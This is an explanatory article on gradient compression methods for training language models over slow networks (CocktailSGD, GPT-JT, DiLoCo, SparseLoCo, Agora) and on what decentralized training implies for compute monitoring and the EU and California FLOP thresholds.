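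Quantization can shrink 16-bit numbers by a factor of 16 at most, and each bit it removes roughly doubles the rounding error.

The savings multiply because each method compresses the output of the previous one. The example settings in Wang and colleagues' code keep a random 10% of the parameters, then the largest 20% of those, and send them with 4 bits each. Counting only the values, this compresses the data by 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 times.

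The real factor is lower because the positions take up space too. Per parameter of the model, the message contains:

| Part of the message | Calculation | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 10% × 20% × 4 bits | 0.08 |
| Bitmap of positions | 10% × 1 bit | 0.10 |
| Total | | 0.18 |

Dividing 16 bits by 0.18 gives a compression factor of about 89, and positions take up more than half of the message. Drawing a random tenth of the parameters before applying top-K keeps the bitmap small. If the software picked the largest 2% directly from all parameters, it would send the same number of values, but the bitmap would need a full bit per parameter and the factor would drop to about 15.

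Compressing the 6-billion-parameter model's gradients by a factor of 89 shrinks them from 12 GB to 135 MB. Sending them once at 500 Mbps then takes about 2 seconds instead of more than 3 minutes.

### Leftovers and late arrivals

Throwing away most of an update can send training in the wrong direction. Suppose three machines have the gradients (−5, 4, 4), (4, −5, 4) and (4, 4, −5), and each sends only the entry with the largest absolute value. The true average is 1 in every position, but the average of what they send is −5/3, which has the wrong sign.

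The usual remedy is error compensation, also known as error feedback. Each machine stores what it did not send and adds it to the next gradient before compressing again, so large values dropped in one step are sent in a later one. In the notation of *DECo-SGD* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a machine with gradient g and leftover e sends C(g + e) and keeps g + e − C(g + e) for the next step. If the first machine in the example computes the same gradient again, it now has (−5, 8, 8) and sends an 8.

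Yuan's lecture describes how CocktailSGD applies this idea. Every machine keeps training its own copy of the model and lets its changes accumulate. At each exchange, the random draw selects some of the parameters, and the machine compresses all the changes made to them since they were last selected. A parameter skipped nine times in a row therefore has ten steps' worth of changes to compress when it is next selected.

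The exchange runs in the background while the GPUs compute the next step. If it finishes before the computation does, communication adds no time. The result arrives one step late, so each machine works with slightly outdated information about the others.

Combining the results is less convenient than with ordinary gradients because each machine picks different top values, so an all-reduce can't simply add them up. Qi and colleagues explain that a server has to collect the messages, add them and compress the sum again before sending it back.

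*Qsparse-local-SGD* (2019) had already combined sparsification, quantization, error compensation and several local steps between exchanges. CocktailSGD added the random draw, which takes little compute, before top-K and applied the approach to much larger models.

### How well CocktailSGD works

Wang and colleagues report that they compressed data by up to 117 times without harming convergence when fine-tuning models with up to 20 billion parameters. At 500 Mbps, training was about 1.2 times slower than on a data center network. The factor of 117 is plausible even if the data sent includes the positions of the kept values, since keeping 10% instead of 20% in the top-K step of the example above gives a factor of 114. Yuan's lecture also compares CocktailSGD with uncompressed 16-bit training, which is a fairer baseline than the 32-bit one in the AQ-SGD paper.

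An independent test by Lu and colleagues found that CocktailSGD saves time. They trained a small GPT model on four machines connected by links with 100 Mbps of bandwidth and 100 milliseconds of latency. Training took 6,397 seconds to reach the target quality without compression and 1,525 seconds with CocktailSGD, which was 4.2 times as fast.

Their own method, DeCo-SGD, was faster still. CocktailSGD keeps its settings fixed, while DeCo-SGD measures the network during training and adjusts the amount of compression and the length of the delay. Across eight combinations of model and network, it was 1.11 to 1.30 times as fast as CocktailSGD, and 1.37 times in the best case the paper reports. The models were a small GPT and an image classifier, so the size of the gain for a model with billions of parameters is unknown.

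Lu and colleagues also prove that delay makes the harm from compression grow exponentially. In their analysis, the harm depends on

φ = (1 − δ) / (δ × (1 − δ/2)^τ)

where δ is the fraction of the gradient that a machine sends and τ is the delay in steps. This sounds worse for CocktailSGD than it is. With δ = 0.02, φ is 49 without delay and 49.5 with a delay of one step, a difference of 1%. Nearly all of the harm in the formula comes from sending so little, and a long delay would be needed before the exponential part mattered.

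Qi and colleagues argue that such aggressive compression lets each machine's model drift away from the shared one, which hurts convergence. For pretraining, they prefer milder compression and many local steps between exchanges, in the style of DiLoCo, a later method. Although they were promoting a rival system, their concern is reasonable because CocktailSGD's results come from fine-tuning, which changes a model relatively little.

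### GPT-JT

Together presented GPT-JT, the group's best-known model from this period, in *Releasing GPT-JT powered by open-source AI* on November 29, 2022. Together started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters from the research collective EleutherAI, and trained it on another 3.53 billion tokens, first on general text and then on a mixture of general text, instructions and worked reasoning. The training used four copies of the model, each on two A100 GPUs, with links of up to 1 Gbps between the copies.

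Ordinary data parallelism would have moved 633 TB per machine, which Together estimated would take 1,440 hours. The actual run moved 12.7 TB, about 50 times less. The same calculation gives about 28 hours of communication at 1 Gbps, some of which can overlap with computation. Together said training took less than 50% longer, and Yuan said in a 2023 lecture that it took 30% longer than on a 100 Gbps network.

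Yuan's slides list CocktailSGD as the training method for GPT-JT, but the release post describes a simpler method that combines an optimizer based on the group's earlier work with local training that randomly skips communication. The post doesn't mention top-K or the name CocktailSGD, which Wang and colleagues announced five months later, in April 2023. GPT-JT therefore probably used an early version, with random skipping as the forerunner of the random draw. Wortsman, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) went further in *lo-fi*, which Together names as one of its inspirations. They fine-tuned models on several machines without any communication during training.

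On RAFT, a collection of text classification tasks, GPT-JT beat most other models, including some with more than 100 billion parameters. Much of this success came from the training data and GPT-J itself, since training over a slow network can at best match the result of training over a fast one. The run was also small. It used 3.53 billion tokens, about 1% of the 300 billion used for GPT-3, and EleutherAI had already done the pretraining.

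## What the results mean for monitoring compute

Compute monitoring means tracking chips, clusters or training runs to oversee AI development. Its usual premise, as described in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), is that training the most advanced models takes large data centers, which are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. The premise would fail if GPUs scattered over the internet could train those models.

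Yuan and colleagues raise this problem in the scheduling paper's note on social impact, warning that decentralization could make cheap computing power harder to control and bring on the dangers of foundation models sooner. They conclude by calling for "new governance structures" but don't propose any.

Two laws already impose duties on AI developers based on the total computing in a training run, measured in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 and includes later fine-tuning in the total. Both thresholds apply wherever the chips are, so scattering them doesn't remove the duties. But a regulator might not notice a scattered run, and if hundreds of strangers contribute to it, it may be unclear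 who the developer is.

### How far the early runs were from the thresholds

The usual estimate is that training a language model takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. GPT-JT's fine-tuning therefore took 6 × 6 billion × 3.53 billion, or about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. The European and Californian thresholds are almost 80,000 and 800,000 times higher, respectively.

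The 32 rented A40s in the scheduling paper had a peak speed of 149.7 trillion operations per second each. The best run used 29.7% of that for training, so together they performed about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, GPT-3 would have taken 7 years to train, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 2,200 years. The research organization Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep training runs shorter than about nine months. Finishing 10^26 FLOP in that time would require about 95,000 A40s, even if adding machines did not reduce efficiency.

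The group's methods lower the networking requirement, but training still takes as many chips, if not slightly more, because slow links leave each GPU idle some of the time. Someone training a model at the threshold still has to obtain tens of thousands of data center GPUs, or far more gaming cards.

### What later projects kept and what they replaced

Researchers still cite the group's papers. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) cites the scheduler, and *SPICE* (2026) cites CocktailSGD. But the largest runs since the group's papers came out have used other methods, some of them closely related.

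The biggest change was to communicate less often. CocktailSGD exchanges compressed updates at every step. In DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2023), each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their accumulated changes. Epoch AI's review of the field, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), reports that 500 steps between exchanges caused only a small loss in performance. Sending a 6-billion-parameter model's gradients at 1 Gbps takes 96 seconds, or about a fifth of a second per step when spread over 500 steps.

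DiLoCo gets less efficient as the number of model copies grows. According to figures that Epoch AI cites, going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. A rough extrapolation to 10,000 copies suggests that a run would need six times as much compute as a centralized one, so a volunteer network would need more chips than a data center to reach the same result.

In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to pretrain INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 sites, each with eight H100 GPUs, exchanged 8-bit updates every 100 steps. The run took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly 500 times as much as GPT-JT's fine-tuning.

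SparseLoCo combines DiLoCo's rare exchanges with the main ingredients of CocktailSGD: top-K sparsification, quantization and error compensation. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it to pretrain a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Every 30 steps, each participant divided its accumulated changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each.

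Each value also needs 12 bits to mark its position in the block, so the message contains 64/4,096 × (2 + 12), or about 0.22 bits per parameter, six sevenths of which is position data. Lidin and colleagues report compression of more than 146 times, which matches this calculation if the uncompressed gradients have 32 bits. The factor is 73 relative to 16-bit gradients, a little lower than the 89 in the CocktailSGD example. SparseLoCo's main advantage over CocktailSGD is therefore that it communicates only every 30 steps.

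The resulting model was respectable by older standards. Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use it in 2023 or 2024. It answered 67.1% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. INTELLECT-1 had scored 32.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

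Lidin and colleagues write that each 20-minute round of computing needed only 70 seconds of communication, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. That is hard to believe, because each participant's message was about 2 GB, and downloading 19 of them at that speed takes 10 minutes. The 70 seconds would roughly fit a limit of 500 megabytes per second. If that is what they meant, the run needed download speeds about eight times the stated limit.

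Anyone could join the Covenant-72B training run without approval, but each participant needed at least eight B200s, which are expensive data center GPUs. This was not a network of home computers either. About 20 participants contributed at a time. At full strength they did about 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second, by the formula above, so they would have needed roughly 40 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

### Splitting the model among volunteers

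People with ordinary GPUs can join only if the software splits the model between them, which brings back the problem of sending activations. The company Pluralis Research solves this by changing the model. Its method, Protocol Models, forces the activations between stages into a small subspace, so machines can send far fewer numbers, cutting traffic by about a factor of 100. Unlike AQ-SGD, it suits pretraining, because it doesn't rely on saved activations.

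Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the largest test of this approach. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, pretrained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the system routed work around missing machines, as SWARM does. It processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralized cluster of H100s, and the model's loss stayed close to that of a centralized run. This is much better evidence for training on home GPUs than anything from the ETH group, though the model is small by current standards.

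A model with more parameters doesn't always take more compute to train. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz presents a 100-billion-parameter run on 48 A100s in five US data centers as the largest of its kind. The developers stopped it after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so it used about 1/700 as much compute as Covenant-72B. The run showed that the system could handle a model of that size, but it didn't produce a trained model.

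| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | Factor below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-JT (fine-tuning, 2022) | 6 billion | 3.53 billion | 1.3 × 10^20 | 800,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 210 |
| Agora's 8.6B model (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 3,900 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 150,000 |

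Together did not take part in this race. It trained its next open models, RedPajama-INCITE, on the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2023. The company had set out to replace expensive clusters, but it now rents out clusters of data center GPUs with fast connections.

### Could scattered GPUs catch up?

In its December 2025 review, Epoch AI concluded that decentralized training is technically feasible at the scale of the largest models but unlikely to reach it this decade. The compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year for the largest centralized runs. The centralized runs still used about 1,000 times as much compute. If both trends continued, the gap would close in five and a half years, in the middle of 2031.

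The first half of that conclusion, on feasibility, is an extrapolation. Epoch AI starts from INTELLECT-1 and estimates that stronger compression would allow 64 times as much computing, and that sending data during computation would allow another factor of 4. Together, these would allow a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold but about 30 times smaller than Grok 4, the largest known run in Epoch AI's summary, at 5 × 10^26. Covenant-72B has since used much stronger compression than the estimate assumed, so the limit is probably higher. But nobody has tested these methods together near that size.

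The growth rate looks doubtful too. Epoch AI put the largest decentralized runs of 2025 between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and none of the 2026 runs in the table exceeds that range. A single large run could change this. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), the blockchain network that hosted Covenant-72B now plans a model with a trillion parameters. Training it would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 250 times as much as Covenant-72B, assuming 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, and every parameter in use for every token. The network has since published only a 10-billion-parameter model, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, and a 110-billion-parameter starting point with random weights, which greyAll, in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, describes as not yet pretrained.

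It is less clear where the chips would come from. Epoch AI estimates that Folding@home at its peak could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days if every operation had gone into training. At the A40 cluster's 29.7% utilization, the total would be about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation and AI training are different workloads, so the figures don't carry over directly. Epoch AI's more optimistic comparison is with Bitcoin, whose mining hardware cost about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin miners earn money from every machine they add, and training networks would have to offer a similar incentive.

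FLOP thresholds also measure a model's abilities imperfectly. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing to reach the same ability, so a decentralized model could be dangerous even if it was trained with well under 10^26 FLOP. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI expects decentralized models to trail the best models by less than the gap in computing suggests.

### One owner or many

The term "decentralized training" is used for two different things. Kryś and colleagues suggest calling training "distributed" when one organization coordinates several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" when a community provides the machines and no central organization coordinates them. By that definition, GPT-JT was a distributed run, because Together was in charge of the whole job.

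Slow links hardly matter in the first case. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 US sites, with dedicated fiber carrying 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites. That is 12 million times the 500 Mbps that CocktailSGD was designed for. Even the smallest site would draw 300 megawatts, so spreading out the run would not hide it. Epoch AI expects companies to build single large campuses first and link sites only when they can't get enough power in one place.

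The governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think monitoring would still work in this case. They told Transformer, in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for the most advanced models, even when all their data centers are counted together. A government can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already collect data on what their customers use. New fiber routes between sites are also easy to notice.

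Public data partly supports these arguments. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* explorer covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at just 86 sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes related projects that estimate who owns the chips and who uses them. If an outside research group can find that much, a government with legal powers could presumably find more. But the explorer still misses more than half of the world's AI compute, and the argument from concentrated ownership is weaker for volunteer networks, whose GPUs belong to many people.

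For volunteer networks, Kryś and colleagues worry most about shutdown. If machines coordinate directly with each other, there may be nobody a government could order to stop a dangerous run. They note that no training network worked entirely this way by 2025. The 2026 runs didn't either, so a regulator would know whom to contact. In Covenant-72B, a validator program determined which participants' updates counted, and participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare. In Agora, every machine joins through a single gatekeeper program, and Pluralis hosts the services that save and monitor the run.

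With Agora, no participant ever holds the complete model. Pluralis wants to make it impossible to extract the weights, so that the model's value stays with the network that trained it. This could prevent theft, but it could also mean that no single participant can hand the model over for safety testing.

Reinforcement learning could weaken monitoring sooner than pretraining. In this later stage of training, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score best. Separate machines can generate these attempts independently, just as they could answer the benchmark questions in Together's first big job, so the network matters less. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines this way to train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. According to Kryś and colleagues, the trained model seems to have performed worse than the original, though the cause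 is unclear. Transformer's article gives reinforcement learning as the main reason its reassuring conclusion might not last.

Thresholds based only on cluster size may therefore not be enough. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends adding chip tracking, whistleblower protections, and limits based on memory as well as computing power. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to stay useful, since low-communication training changes how developers can combine chips but not how many they need. They also see benefits in decentralized training, such as less concentrated power over AI, and think governments may not need to intervene if it stays far enough behind centralized training and defenses improve in the meantime.
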